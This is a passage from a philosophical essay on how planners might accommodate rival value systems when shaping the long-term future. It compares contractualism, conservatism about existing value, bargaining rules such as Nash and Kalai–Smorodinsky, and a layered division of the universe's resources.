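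Whichever rule is right, the argument gives a planner reason to accommodate only views she thinks might be true. If she is certain that a view is false, it has no delegates and no bargaining power, and its total loss adds nothing to the expected shortfall. This may be welcome when the view is odious. But the argument also gives an engineer who is certain that total utilitarianism is correct no reason to spare the river, and the pilgrims might think he owes it to them to spare it anyway.

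### What people could reasonably refuse

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon put this kind of justification at the centre of ethics in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that people act wrongly when they break principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. To test a principle, one asks who would bear the heaviest burden if everyone followed it, and whether an alternative would spare that person without burdening anyone else as heavily.

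Scanlon compares these burdens one person at a time. In his best-known example, a technician named Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks they should do so at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer's disappointment comes close to Jones's pain.

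This explains the horror that James expected his audience to feel at the bargain that made millions happy on the condition that one person be tortured. The tortured person could reasonably refuse, and none of the millions would have as strong a complaint if the bargain fell through. It also supports Häggström's objection that a loss does not become acceptable just because it is a small fraction of the whole, since the person who bears the loss bears all of it.

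The pilgrims could make a similar complaint. They would lose the place they have built their lives around, while the engineers would lose some time and a convenient site by building elsewhere. The engineers offer long lives and freedom of worship in return, and a person's gains can offset that person's losses. But the engineers could provide both benefits without flooding the shrines, so the pilgrims can reasonably refuse to give up their river in exchange.

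John Rawls asked a related question about political power in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that free people who reason carefully and in good faith will go on disagreeing about religion and morality, because the evidence is complex and their life experiences differ. So he looked for principles of justice that people with very different outlooks could each support for their own moral reasons. He called such agreement an overlapping consensus. A Christian might support freedom of worship because forced faith is worthless to God, and a follower of Kant might support it because people should govern their own lives.

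Doubt about one's own values has much in common with disagreement with other people, but philosophers have mostly written about the two separately. In *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, Barrett and Schmidt (2024) aim to connect the two lines of research. They contrast both with what they call the first-order moral approach, in which political philosophers find the correct moral theory and then apply it to laws and institutions. An engineer follows that approach if he builds the dam simply because he is sure that utilitarianism is true.

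Rawls supports the no-loss requirement less than he may seem to. His consensus covers the basic terms on which people live together, which they can accept while getting results they dislike. A citizen whose side loses a fair election has a loss to mourn, but Rawls would not conclude that the constitution had failed. He also agreed with Berlin that there is "no social world without loss", because every society leaves out some ways of life that realise important values.

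A defender might answer that Rawls was thinking of one crowded society, and that a universe of separate worlds could include far more ways of life. But space alone wouldn't save all of them. Rawls expected some ways of life to die out under just institutions because too few people would freely follow them. If a community survives only by preventing its children from leaving, its survival would still conflict with their freedom on a planet of its own.

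The main objection to this argument is that people owe justification to persons, but the no-loss requirement concerns value systems, and the two often don't correspond one to one. Nardo's weekend partygoer, for example, is one person with two value systems. Scanlon would ask whether the partygoer has a complaint, but not whether the part of them that likes parties has a separate one.

People can also have a strong complaint about something they don't see as a loss. The women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh had apparently felt no anger about their lack of clean water. They could still have reasonably rejected the arrangements that left them without it, because anyone in their position has reason to want clean water, whatever they have learned to expect. Conversely, a man who wants every galaxy turned into a monument to himself would lose almost everything he values in any fair future, but he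 could not reasonably refuse to share.

Scanlon's theory is especially unhelpful to total utilitarians. He allows people to object to a principle because of what it would do to them or to others in their position, but not merely because the world would contain less value. If the galaxies stay empty, total utilitarians may be disappointed and see their life's work fail, and that counts for something. But the lost happiness, which is nearly all that matters to a total utilitarian, gives nobody a complaint because the beings who would have enjoyed it never exist.

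The best reply is that value systems matter because people live by them. Someone who has organised a whole life around a faith, a craft or a cause has a strong personal reason to want it to survive, and a fair society would give weight to that reason. But this reply supports only a weaker requirement, which protects a value system to the extent that people's lives depend on it. Under that requirement, a view with no living followers gets no protection of its own, and the pilgrims get more than someone who recently adopted total utilitarianism.

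This version uses a fair share as its baseline. The strength of a person's complaint depends on how much the alternatives would burden everyone else, so nobody can complain simply because they missed the best future their values could have had. The present world isn't the baseline either. For example, a slaveholder in 1850 had no reasonable objection to abolition, because every alternative that spared him placed a far heavier burden on the people he enslaved.

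### Keeping what already exists

People who value the river could get a fair share and still lose the river itself, which no copy could replace. In "Rescuing Conservatism", an essay published in 2011, after his death, the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. Suppose a museum could melt down an old bronze statue worth 10 points, on some scale of artistic value, and cast a new one worth 11. Someone who wants as much value as possible should melt it. Cohen thought this person had misunderstood what it is to value the statue, because they care about the amount of value in the world, whereas people who value the statue care about that particular object.

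Cohen also described a more personal kind of attachment. He had kept the same pencil eraser for decades and would not have wanted to exchange it for a perfect new one, although he didn't expect anyone else to treasure it. The river could matter in both ways. Visitors might see that it is beautiful, and the pilgrims would have an attachment to it that the visitors lacked.

Cohen's argument supports the baseline that counts the destruction of anything irreplaceable as a loss. It also avoids the worst feature of using the whole present world as the baseline, which is that it gives the slaveholder a claim to keep slaves. Cohen wanted to conserve things that have value, and he did not think injustice was among them.

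One worry is that this turns a common bias into a principle, since people tend to overvalue what they already have. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs to some participants, and those participants typically asked about twice as much to sell a mug as the others would pay to buy one. The owners had held the mugs for only a few minutes, hardly long enough to discover any special value in them.

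Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) proposed the reversal test to detect this bias. Under the test, people who object to both increasing and reducing something need to explain why the present amount is best. For example, someone who opposes having either more shrines or fewer should be able to say why the current number is better.

Cohen can reasonably answer this test without claiming that the existing river is better than every alternative. Parents can love their child without thinking theirs is the best child possible, and they would have loved a different child if they had had one. Similarly, Cohen could accept that if the shrines had been built in another valley, people would now have reason to protect that valley.

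But this answer works better for parents than for people planning a future on everyone's behalf, because which valuable things exist today depends partly on who had the power to build and destroy them. Suppose that, a century before the pilgrims faced the engineers, an earlier government had flooded the shrines of a neighbouring people. Cohen's bias would protect the pilgrims' river, which still exists, but would do nothing for the neighbours, who have already suffered the kind of loss it is supposed to prevent. Planners would need some other principle, such as a fair share, to help them.

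The bias also does nothing for people who mourn value that nobody ever created. Cohen did not think it was absolute, so a large enough gain could justify destroying something, but it is hard to say how large. By Häggström's figures for the Milky Way, conversion might produce 10²¹ times as many beings as a preserve would hold, and happier ones. Even if planners counted everything in the preserve as existing value and gave it a thousand times its ordinary weight, conversion would still be worth at least 10¹⁸ times as much. They would have to multiply the preserve's value by more than 10²¹ to save it, and if they gave all existing value that much weight, they could not justify demolishing a pleasant old shed to build a hospital.

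Planners could avoid choosing a weight by treating Cohen's bias as one of the views they are unsure about. If they gave it some delegates in Newberry and Ord's parliament, the utilitarians would get no extra votes for their enormous numbers. The delegates for existing things could ask for Earth, its rivers and perhaps the surrounding galaxy, and offer their votes on everything else in return. The utilitarian delegates would have good reason to accept, since they would give up only about a hundred-billionth of the galaxies.

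## How does the requirement compare with Pareto, bargaining and other rules of social choice?

A deal falls slightly short of the no-loss requirement even if the utilitarian delegates lose only a hundred-billionth of the galaxies. Economists and mathematicians have devised many rules to choose one outcome for parties who rank the outcomes differently. Most of these rules are less strict than the requirement, and they still select an outcome when every option leaves someone with a loss.

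### One future at the top of every ranking

Suppose each value system v gives every feasible future f a score, written u_v(f). The shortfall of v in that future is its highest feasible score minus the score it gets there:

R_v(f) = max u_v(g) − u_v(f), with the maximum taken over every feasible future g.

If the baseline is each view's best feasible future, no view has a loss when R_v(f) = 0 for every v. This requires a single feasible future that ranks first, or ties for first, under every view. Its scores then equal the utopia point, the list of the highest scores each view could reach if it alone decided. In the planner's choice among an Earth-only future, a happiness-only future and a compromise, the utopia point is 100 for both views, and none of the three futures reaches it.

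A future with no shortfalls is Pareto efficient, meaning that no feasible alternative is better for one value system and worse for none. But a Pareto-efficient future can leave huge shortfalls. The Earth-only future is efficient even though total utilitarianism scores 0 in it, because any change would be worse for the ordinary-life view. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two nations that might build a powerful AI system together. A system that served one nation and ignored the other would be Pareto efficient, but Critch points out that nobody would expect the nations to agree on it.

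Economists usually apply the Pareto test to people's welfare or preferences, and the result can change when it is applied to value systems instead. Suppose a tax reform makes everyone slightly worse off but treats them much more fairly. The usual test favours the old tax because everyone is better off under it. Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, argues that someone who takes fairness seriously might still call the reform an improvement. Amartya Sen's liberal paradox shows a similar conflict between the Pareto test and personal liberty. If fairness counts as a value system, neither tax is better according to every value system, and people who value fairness have a loss to mourn under the old tax.

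Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva tried to accommodate such values while keeping the usual test. They judged small tax changes by giving a dollar more weight for some people than for others, for reasons that could include fairness. Sher proves that unless the weights have an essentially utilitarian structure, these judgements can form a cycle in which every tax is judged worse than another.

The exact no-loss requirement needs very little information. A planner has to know which futures rank highest on each view, but not by how much, and never has to compare the value of a holy river with that of a galaxy of happy beings. The planner loses this advantage when no future ranks highest on every view and the most they can hope for is one that leaves almost nothing to mourn.

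### Small losses need a scale

A percentage of the best possible score means something only if the scale has a fixed zero. The pilgrims score 70 out of 100 in the future with the dam, or 70%. If someone adds 900 to all their scores, every preference and every gap stays the same, but the future with the dam now scores 970 out of 1,000, or 97%. Forethought's coin-toss test sets zero at near-term extinction. That works badly for a pessimist who thinks extinction would be better than most feasible futures, because those futures then score below zero.

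A planner could instead measure each view's scores from its worst option to its best, but then an option nobody would choose can change the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Abdullah, who must choose among four grant applications and is unsure whether all sentient animals matter morally or only humans do.

| Application | All animals matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
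| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

The disease programme beats the rat experiment on both views, so Abdullah should presumably choose as if nobody had proposed the experiment. Suppose he has equal confidence in both views, rescales each one to run from 0 to 1, and adds the results. Without the rat experiment, the disease programme wins by 1.4 to 1 over cash. With the experiment included, cash wins by 1.86 to 1.83. The experiment is so bad for animals that the differences among the other three applications become small on the all-animals scale, so the humans-only view determines the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest using only the Pareto-efficient options to set the scales, which excludes the rat experiment.

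Planners could avoid a common scale by using thresholds. The pilgrims might ask for an intact river and the utilitarians for 99% of the galaxies, and a future would pass if it met both demands. But each side then has a reason to ask for too much. Critch raises a similar worry about negotiations over a shared AI system, where one party might exaggerate what it could get without a deal to win better terms.

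Counting places in each ranking works no better, because a future's place doesn't show how much is lost. Among a million feasible futures, the pilgrims' second choice might already lack the river, or their ten-thousandth might differ from their favourite only in the colour of the shrine gates.

### Two resources and two sides

Two formulas lie behind Nardo's example of near and distant resources. Let x be the share of near resources that goes to exotic values, and y their share of distant resources. The mundane score U_m and the exotic score U_e are:

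U_m = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

U_e = x + 100y

| Division | Mundane score | Exotic score |
|---|---|---|
| Mundane side takes everything (x = 0, y = 0) | 101 | 0 |
| Exotic side takes everything (x = 1, y = 1) | 0 | 101 |
| Equal shares of both (x = ½, y = ½) | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Near to mundane, distant to exotic (x = 0, y = 1) | 100 | 100 |
| Near to exotic, distant to mundane (x = 1, y = 0) | 1 | 1 |

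The utopia point is 101 for both sides. Division by preference, which gives the near share to the mundane side and the distant share to the exotic side, falls just short of it. Equal shares are not even Pareto efficient, because both sides do better under division by preference.

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash gave both sides' gains equal weight, so his rule picks the agreement with the largest product of gains. If the two sides get equal shares unless they agree, each gains 49.5 from the division by preference, for a product of about 2,450. If the exotic side then gave up 1% of its distant resources, the mundane side would score 100.01 and the exotic side 99, and the product would fall to about 2,401. The product falls because the mundane side has so little use for distant galaxies that it gains far less from them than the exotic side loses.

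Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule. A planner works out the most each side could gain without leaving the other worse off than it would be with no agreement. The rule picks the efficient agreement that gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In this case the mundane side could reach 100.495 while leaving the exotic side its 50.5, a gain of 49.995, and the exotic side could gain the same. The division by preference gives each side 99% of its largest possible gain, so this rule chooses it too.

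The agreement between the two rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rules are efficient and give symmetric sides equal scores. The two sides here are exactly symmetric, and only one efficient division gives them equal scores, so any rule with those two features would produce it.

A weighted sum gives stronger support, because it can give the two sides different weights. It works like expected choiceworthiness, with these weights in place of the planner's confidence. Let the mundane side's weight be w and the exotic side's 1 − w. Starting from the division by preference, moving all the near resources to the exotic side subtracts 100w from the total and adds 1 − w, so the total rises only if w is below 1/101. Moving all the distant resources to the mundane side instead adds w and subtracts 100(1 − w), so the total rises only if w is above 100/101. The division by preference therefore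 has the highest total for any mundane weight between about 1% and 99%.

This tolerance depends on how much the two sides' preferences differ. If each side values its preferred kind of resource k times as much as the other kind, instead of 100 times, the division by preference gives each side k/(k + 1) of its best score. A weighted sum chooses that division for any mundane weight between 1/(k + 1) and k/(k + 1).

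| k | Each side's share of its best score | Mundane weights that select the division |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 1% to 99% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% to 90% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% to 75% |
| 1 | 50% | only 50%, where every division ties |

Each side would have to care nine times as much about its own kind of resource as about the other kind for both to reach the 90% that Forethought requires of a near-best future. The choice of weights also matters most where the losses are largest.

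### Measuring down from the utopia point

Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule measure gains from the disagreement point. Rules that instead measure losses from the utopia point are closer to the no-loss requirement.

The best known is minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 for people who don't know which state of the world they are in. To apply it to value systems instead, a planner finds the largest shortfall each future leaves any value system, then picks the future where that shortfall is smallest. If some future tops every ranking, its largest shortfall is zero and the rule chooses it. In Nardo's example, the rule chooses the division by preference, which leaves each side 1 point short, while equal shares would leave each side 50.5 points short.

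Adding a future can change which of the other futures minimax regret selects. Suppose the pilgrims and the utilitarians score three futures as follows.

| Future | Pilgrims | Utilitarians |
|---|---|---|
| Launch from another site | 100 | 60 |
| Build the dam | 70 | 80 |
| Turn Earth into hedonium | 0 | 120 |

If nobody knows how to make hedonium, the other site leaves the utilitarians 20 points short and the dam leaves the pilgrims 30 points short, so the rule picks the other site. If someone then works out how to make hedonium, the utilitarians' best feasible score rises to 120. The other site now leaves them 60 points short and the dam leaves them 40 short, so the rule picks the dam. The pilgrims lose their river because a hedonium future became feasible, even though the rule rejects that future.

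A defender could say that the utilitarians do have more to mourn if they could have had more. But measuring loss against the best available future gives each side a reason to search for extravagant futures that it has no hope of getting. Abdullah's rat experiment could not cause this problem, though, because some alternative is better on every view. Adding an option like that never raises anyone's best score, so it doesn't change the shortfalls.

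In a 1973 paper, the mathematician P. L. Yu described a wider family of such rules, later known as compromise programming. The planner picks the feasible future closest to the utopia point, measuring distance by raising each shortfall to a power p, adding the results and taking the p-th root. When p is 1, the shortfalls add up, so small gains for many views can make up for one view's ruin. Larger values of p give large shortfalls more influence, and as p grows without limit, the rule becomes minimax regret, which counts only the largest shortfall.

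The choice of p is a moral judgment about how much worse a concentrated loss is than a spread-out one. The no-loss requirement seems to call for a high p, because it doesn't let gains elsewhere cancel one view's loss. But these rules depend on a shared scale. If someone doubles all the utilitarians' scores, their shortfalls double and the planner gives them more, whereas the outcome under either bargaining rule would stay the same.

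### Where the rules disagree

All these rules choose the same division in the friendly case, but not when both sides want the same thing. Suppose both sides equally want a single resource, and the exotic side gets a share x of it. The scores are U_m = 1 − x and U_e = x, and each side gets nothing without an agreement. Maximizing a weighted sum gives everything to the side with more weight, even if the weights are 51% and 49%. Nash's rule gives each side half, because x(1 − x) is largest when x is ½. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and minimax regret also give each side half. An equal split may be fair, but each side still misses half of what it wanted, and any division that reduces one side's loss adds to the other's.

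Many cases probably lie between these two extremes. Suppose ships that leave early can reach galaxies that later ships never will, and building them quickly takes materials from near Earth. The exotic side now values all the near resources at 40 and all the distant ones at 60. The mundane side values the near resources at 100 and has no use for the distant ones, so it gives them up happily. The two sides then only have to settle what share x of the near resources goes to the exotic side. The mundane side scores 100 − 100x and the exotic side scores 60 + 40x. Equal shares of everything would be worth 50 to each side.

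| Rule | Near resources to the exotic side | Mundane score | Exotic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum, with equal weights | 0% | 100 | 60 |
| Nash, starting from equal shares | 12.5% | 87.5 | 65 |
| Closest to the utopia point, with p = 2 | 13.8% | 86.2 | 65.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, starting from equal shares | 20% | 80 | 68 |
| Minimax regret | 28.6% | 71.4 | 71.4 |

Nardo claims that when the two sides value resources differently, standard bargaining rules give near resources to mundane values and distant ones to exotic values. These sides do value resources differently, but both bargaining rules still give the exotic side part of the region around Earth, and an eighth of the near resources could easily include the river. If the mundane side kept the whole region, it would gain 50 points over equal shares and the exotic side only 10, and both rules partly correct this imbalance.

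The two bargaining rules also respond differently when new possibilities appear. Suppose the pilgrims and the utilitarians both score 0 without a deal. They could agree on 100 for the pilgrims and 0 for the utilitarians, the reverse, 75 each, or any lottery among these. Nash's rule picks 75 each. Then a new technology allows a settlement worth 100 to the pilgrims and 70 to the utilitarians. Whatever score the pilgrims get, the utilitarians can now do at least as well as before. But Nash's rule now picks the new settlement, so the utilitarians drop from 75 to 70.

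Kalai and Smorodinsky raised this objection to Nash, as *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* explains. They required that a party never lose when its prospects improve in this way, a condition they called monotonicity. Their rule uses a lottery between settlements to give each side about 77 after the new technology arrives.

Nash instead required independence, which means that the parties should still choose the same agreement if other options are removed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule breaks this condition. Suppose the parties have settled on 77 each, and then every settlement worth more than 77 to the utilitarians becomes impossible. The old agreement is still available, but the rule now gives the utilitarians only about 72, because the most they could get has fallen from 100 to 77. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky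 bargaining solutions* explains that no rule of the standard kind can satisfy both conditions.

The no-loss requirement is closer to Kalai and Smorodinsky's approach, which also judges an outcome by the best that each party could have had. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention a defence of this approach, that a party may reasonably change what it aspires to when the best it could get changes. But people might find it perverse that the utilitarians lose points because a future they were never going to get has become impossible.

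With three or more views, equal fractions can also be wasteful. Suppose two peoples each want the same hill to themselves, and a third group wants a distant galaxy that nobody else wants. If the two peoples get half the hill each, a rule that gives everyone the same fraction gives the third group only half the galaxy. Minimax regret permits the same waste, because the largest shortfall stays at half whether or not the third group gets the rest of the galaxy. Planners can fix both rules by continuing to improve the outcome for any view that can gain without making the others worse off.

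### What Harsanyi and Arrow proved

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a few plausible assumptions lead to a weighted sum. Each party ranks lotteries by expected utility, and so does the planner. If all the parties are indifferent between two lotteries, the planner is too. It follows that the planner's score for any outcome must be a weighted sum of the parties' scores. Critch derives a closely related result for two parties with the same beliefs. If the parties can also choose by lottery, a plan is Pareto optimal exactly when some pair of weights gives it the highest weighted sum. (Critch counts a plan as optimal if no alternative is strictly better for both parties.)

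Neither result supports the no-loss requirement. Neither fixes the weights, and a weight of 100% for one side satisfies Critch's condition. Like expected choiceworthiness, a weighted sum can be highest for a future in which one view loses everything, if the other views gain enough.

A planner who wants to avoid total losses may have to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions. In the single-resource case, the planner might think it equally good to give everything to either side, but better to give each side half. On these scores, half is worth as much to each side as a coin toss for the whole. But someone who ranks lotteries by expected utility cannot think a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is better than either of them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that Nash's rule conflicts with expected utility in the same way. The planner could keep Harsanyi's assumptions by arguing that the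 first half of the resource is worth more to each side than the second, but that would change the scores assumed here.

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem is the best-known theorem about combining rankings. Arrow looked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent overall ranking. He required that the overall ranking place one option above another whenever everyone prefers it, that the overall order of two options depend only on how the individuals order those two, and that no single individual always get their way. He proved that no rule meets all these conditions.

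Arrow's theorem is about rules that must work even when rankings conflict, so it doesn't rule out a future that satisfies every view. If one future comes first in every ranking, nobody needs a general rule to choose it. Suppose instead that one view ranks three futures A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each future is then some view's last choice. Two of the three views prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so a majority vote has no stable winner.

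The bargaining rules and minimax regret avoid Arrow's result by using more than rankings and by letting the comparison of two futures depend on other possibilities. That dependence violates Arrow's condition, often called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Greaves and Cotton-Barratt warn that bargaining theorists use the same name for a different condition, due to Nash. Arrow's condition compares cases with the same options but different rankings, while Nash's compares cases with the same preferences but fewer options.

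Value systems sometimes cannot compare certain futures, as when a faith has no teaching about digital minds. Planners who hope to rely only on rankings might therefore relax unanimity very slightly, choosing one future over another if one view cannot compare the two and all the others prefer the first. Sakamoto (2024), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, proves that even this rule can produce a cycle, in which each future is chosen over the next and the last is chosen over the first. The table adapts his proof to three views and six futures. Numbers can be compared only within a column, and a dash means that the view cannot compare that future with the others.

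| Future | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| F2 | 4 | 2 | – |
| F3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| F4 | 2 | – | 4 |
| F5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| F6 | – | 4 | 2 |

Views 1 and 2 rank F1 above F2, and view 3 cannot compare them, so F1 is better. In the same way, each future beats the next, down to F6. But views 2 and 3 rank F6 above F1, and view 1 cannot compare them, so F6 beats F1 and the ranking is circular. Sakamoto shows that this can happen with any number of views, so even the support of 999 views out of 1,000 is not enough to prevent it. To avoid the circle, planners would sometimes have to let a view that cannot compare two futures block a choice that all the other views support. The theorem also makes it harder to compare populations, because people who never exist in one future may be unable to compare it with another.

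### Agreements that look good beforehand

A plan that every side welcomes in advance can still leave one of them with nothing. Critch illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice thinks the cake has a 90% chance of looking red to the robot and a 10% chance of looking green. Bob believes the reverse. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and gives it to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, so both prefer this plan to a certain 20 from half the cake. But once the robot looks at the cake, one of them gets 30 and the other gets nothing.

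Critch proves that every Pareto-optimal plan for parties with different beliefs has to work somewhat like this bet. Each party's prospects must be judged by that party's own beliefs, and as observations come in, the plan must give more weight to whichever party predicted them better. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight rises to 90%, because she gave that result nine times the probability Bob did. The robot then gives her the whole cake, since that scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and splitting it scores 20. Milder disagreements do less damage in this case. If Alice had thought red only 60% likely and Bob had thought green 60% likely, the robot would have split the cake.

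But mild disagreements can build up. Suppose the two sides in Nardo's example start with equal weights and disagree about a long series of observations. Each result is one that the exotic side thought 60% likely and the mundane side thought 40% likely, so the exotic side's relative weight grows by half each time. After twelve observations, its weight is about 130 times the mundane side's. Once that ratio passes 100, the division no longer maximizes the weighted sum, so the efficient plan gives everything to the exotic side. The exotic side gains one point, and the mundane side loses all of its 100.

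Both sides would have agreed to this plan beforehand, because each expected to be the better predictor. The philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, because it depends on beliefs that cannot all be right. In the cake example, Alice and Bob both expect to gain from the bet only because they disagree about the chance of red. Anyone with a single estimate of that chance would expect their scores to add up to 30 under the bet and 40 if they shared the cake.

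It matters whether the no-loss requirement applies to what the parties expect or to what they get. If the pilgrims are sure that the ships will fail and the utilitarians are sure that they will fly, both might want to stake the river valley on the result. If the ships fly, the pilgrims lose their shrines under a contract they wanted. People mourn what happens, which suggests applying the requirement to the outcome, even though this rules out some deals that both sides want. Planners could still let the sides bet, as long as the stakes excluded the valley and anything else a side could not bear to lose.

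## Can value systems be satisfied by dividing space and resources?

The surest way to keep the river valley out of every bet is to give it to the pilgrims permanently and give the utilitarians galaxies that the pilgrims will never want. Nardo proposes dividing the whole reachable universe this way, so that each value system gets the resources its holders care about most. Nardo calls this outcome stratified utopia and gives it only about a 5% chance.

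In Nardo's scheme, near resources are close to Earth, available within the next million years or so, made of ordinary matter, and reachable by ordinary cause and effect. Distant resources include galaxies billions of light-years away, the time after the last stars burn out, and simulated worlds.

### A cosmos in layers

Nardo pictures the universe as an onion with Earth at its centre. Life becomes less familiar with each layer outward from Earth, and Levels 1 to 5 each keep the improvements of the previous level.

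| Level | What it contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | The present world without horrors such as factory farming and extreme poverty |
| 1 | Wiser people and better institutions |
| 2 | Lives that last for centuries |
| 3 | Material abundance |
| 4 | Biological bodies that people can redesign as they like |
| 5 | Mechanical bodies alongside biological ones |
| 6 | Simulated worlds, with minds that still value love, science and achievement |
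| 7 | Non-human minds pursuing things people care about, such as discovery or freedom |
| 8 | Beings with the highest possible welfare, perhaps countless tiny euphoric minds or a single enormous one |
| 9 | Matter arranged to satisfy people's idealised values, perhaps with nobody there to experience anything |

The inner layers take up a tiny part of the total volume, which suits values that need little. Ships could not reach the outer layers for billions of years, which suits people who don't care how soon good things happen. Nardo warns readers not to take the descriptions too seriously.

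Level 9 is the hardest to find appealing. Nardo illustrates it by quoting a passage in which Joe Carlsmith imagines meeting a vastly enhanced version of himself. The enhanced Carlsmith shows him an ideal world of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, and admits that it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith is more drawn to a world of happy puppies, but his enhanced self tells him that choosing it would be a terrible mistake. A layered cosmos would have room for both worlds, so he wouldn't have to choose.

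Planners could instead divide the universe by era, with the first million years for mundane values and everything afterwards for exotic ones. Nardo says mundane values give more weight to the near future, which might seem to favor this division, but objects that people who want their grandchildren to flourish don't want some later generation turned into hedonium, and people who love a sacred place don't want to hand it over at a deadline. People with mundane values would eventually have to give up Earth, whereas a division by place would let them keep their territory permanently.

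Nardo also thinks that borders in space are easier to run than borders in time, and that only borders in space have clear precedents in human government. That overlooks leases such as Britain's 99-year lease of Hong Kong's New Territories, though this precedent is not encouraging, because the people who lived there had no vote on the handover.

Comparing what each side would gain or lose gives a stronger reason. Forethought puts the number of galaxies humanity could ever affect at 20 billion. If utilitarians already had all the others, taking over the Milky Way after a million years would add about a twenty-billionth to their total, while the people who love ordinary life would lose their entire long-term future.

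### Two simpler divisions

In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, the British philosopher David Pearce had earlier proposed a division into only two regions. He thinks classical utilitarians seem committed to converting all accessible matter, including humans and animals, into utilitronium (another name for hedonium), using self-copying probes that spread at nearly the speed of light. Almost everyone finds this prospect unattractive, and Pearce suggests that one reason is the expected loss of self, since people feel that the bliss wouldn't be theirs.

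People find it easier to like minds that still respond to better and worse, but whose low points are richer than the best moments anyone has now. Pearce's compromise is to keep "a negligible island (or archipelago)" of such minds and start converting matter into utilitronium outside it. He calls this inelegant in theory but effective in practice, because most people who refused conversion would presumably be indifferent to what happened to lifeless matter elsewhere. He says most people would likely shrug if asked whether they minded a rock on the far side of the Moon becoming utilitronium.

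Indifference to the fate of one rock is plausible, but it may not extend to 20 billion galaxies. Forethought notes that, from some environmentalist perspectives, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the accessible cosmos as a permanent nature reserve. Pearce's island would also disappoint some people with mundane values, because a life without pain is not the life they know. They would need a smaller island inside his, which is roughly what Nardo's innermost layers provide.

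The bargain Nardo quotes comes from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. It gives the Milky Way to a common-sense utopia and everywhere else to total utilitarians. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes a common-sense utopia as a society of a hundred billion people at any time, all free and wonderfully happy. They choose among many cultures, bargain instead of fighting, and live with a restored natural world in which animals hardly suffer.

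The utilitarians wouldn't need to start with many resources. Forethought gives the example of a multimillionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he might acquire most of the coins, because many of their owners would rather have his money.

Suppose everyone alive received an equal share of the 20 billion galaxies, which comes to more than two each. A pilgrim has no use for two galaxies and would gladly exchange them for a guarantee that nobody will ever dam the river. If one person in a thousand is a utilitarian and everyone else is like the pilgrim, the utilitarians start with 0.1% of the galaxies and could end up with nearly all of them through trade. If people couldn't trade, almost every galaxy would belong to someone who didn't want it. Forethought lists this kind of waste among the lasting mistakes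 people could make in the early years of space settlement.

### What makes a view easy to satisfy

This bargain works so well because everyone else is like the pilgrim. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* provides terms for asking how common that is. It calls a future mostly great, on a given view, if it has more than half the value of the best feasible future. A view is fussy if few of the likely futures are mostly great on that view, and easygoing if many are. As a rough threshold, a view is fussy if it implies that a mostly great future has less than a 1% chance, assuming humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about the very best outcomes.

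A view can be fussy about how many resources people use or about what they use them for. On a linear view, such as total utilitarianism, twice the resources can produce twice the value, without limit. A flourishing society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one twenty-billionth of the possible value. On such a view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia around one star.

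Linear views are probably also fussy about how resources are used. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy that love brought him. Forethought suspects that he was exaggerating, but also cites a small survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If human minds, which are all much alike, can have experiences that differ so much in intensity, the best use of matter might be one very particular arrangement. That arrangement could be as large as a planet that lasts for an epoch, or as small as a sugar-cube-sized computer running a brief moment of bliss. A universe full of people who were merely free and happy could then lack most of the value it might have had.

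Other views are bounded, which means that no world, however large, can exceed some fixed amount of value. Suppose that a common-sense utopia spread over n star systems has n/(n + 1) of the greatest possible value. One system achieves 50%, nine achieve 90% and 99 achieve 99%. Each new system adds less value than the one before.

Division works well for value systems that are fussy about how resources are used, because each group can arrange its own share as it likes. The pilgrims' view is fussy by Forethought's definition, since most likely futures would not preserve one particular river with its original shrines, but preserving it would use almost none of the universe. Value systems that are fussy about quantity are harder to accommodate, because division cannot create more galaxies.

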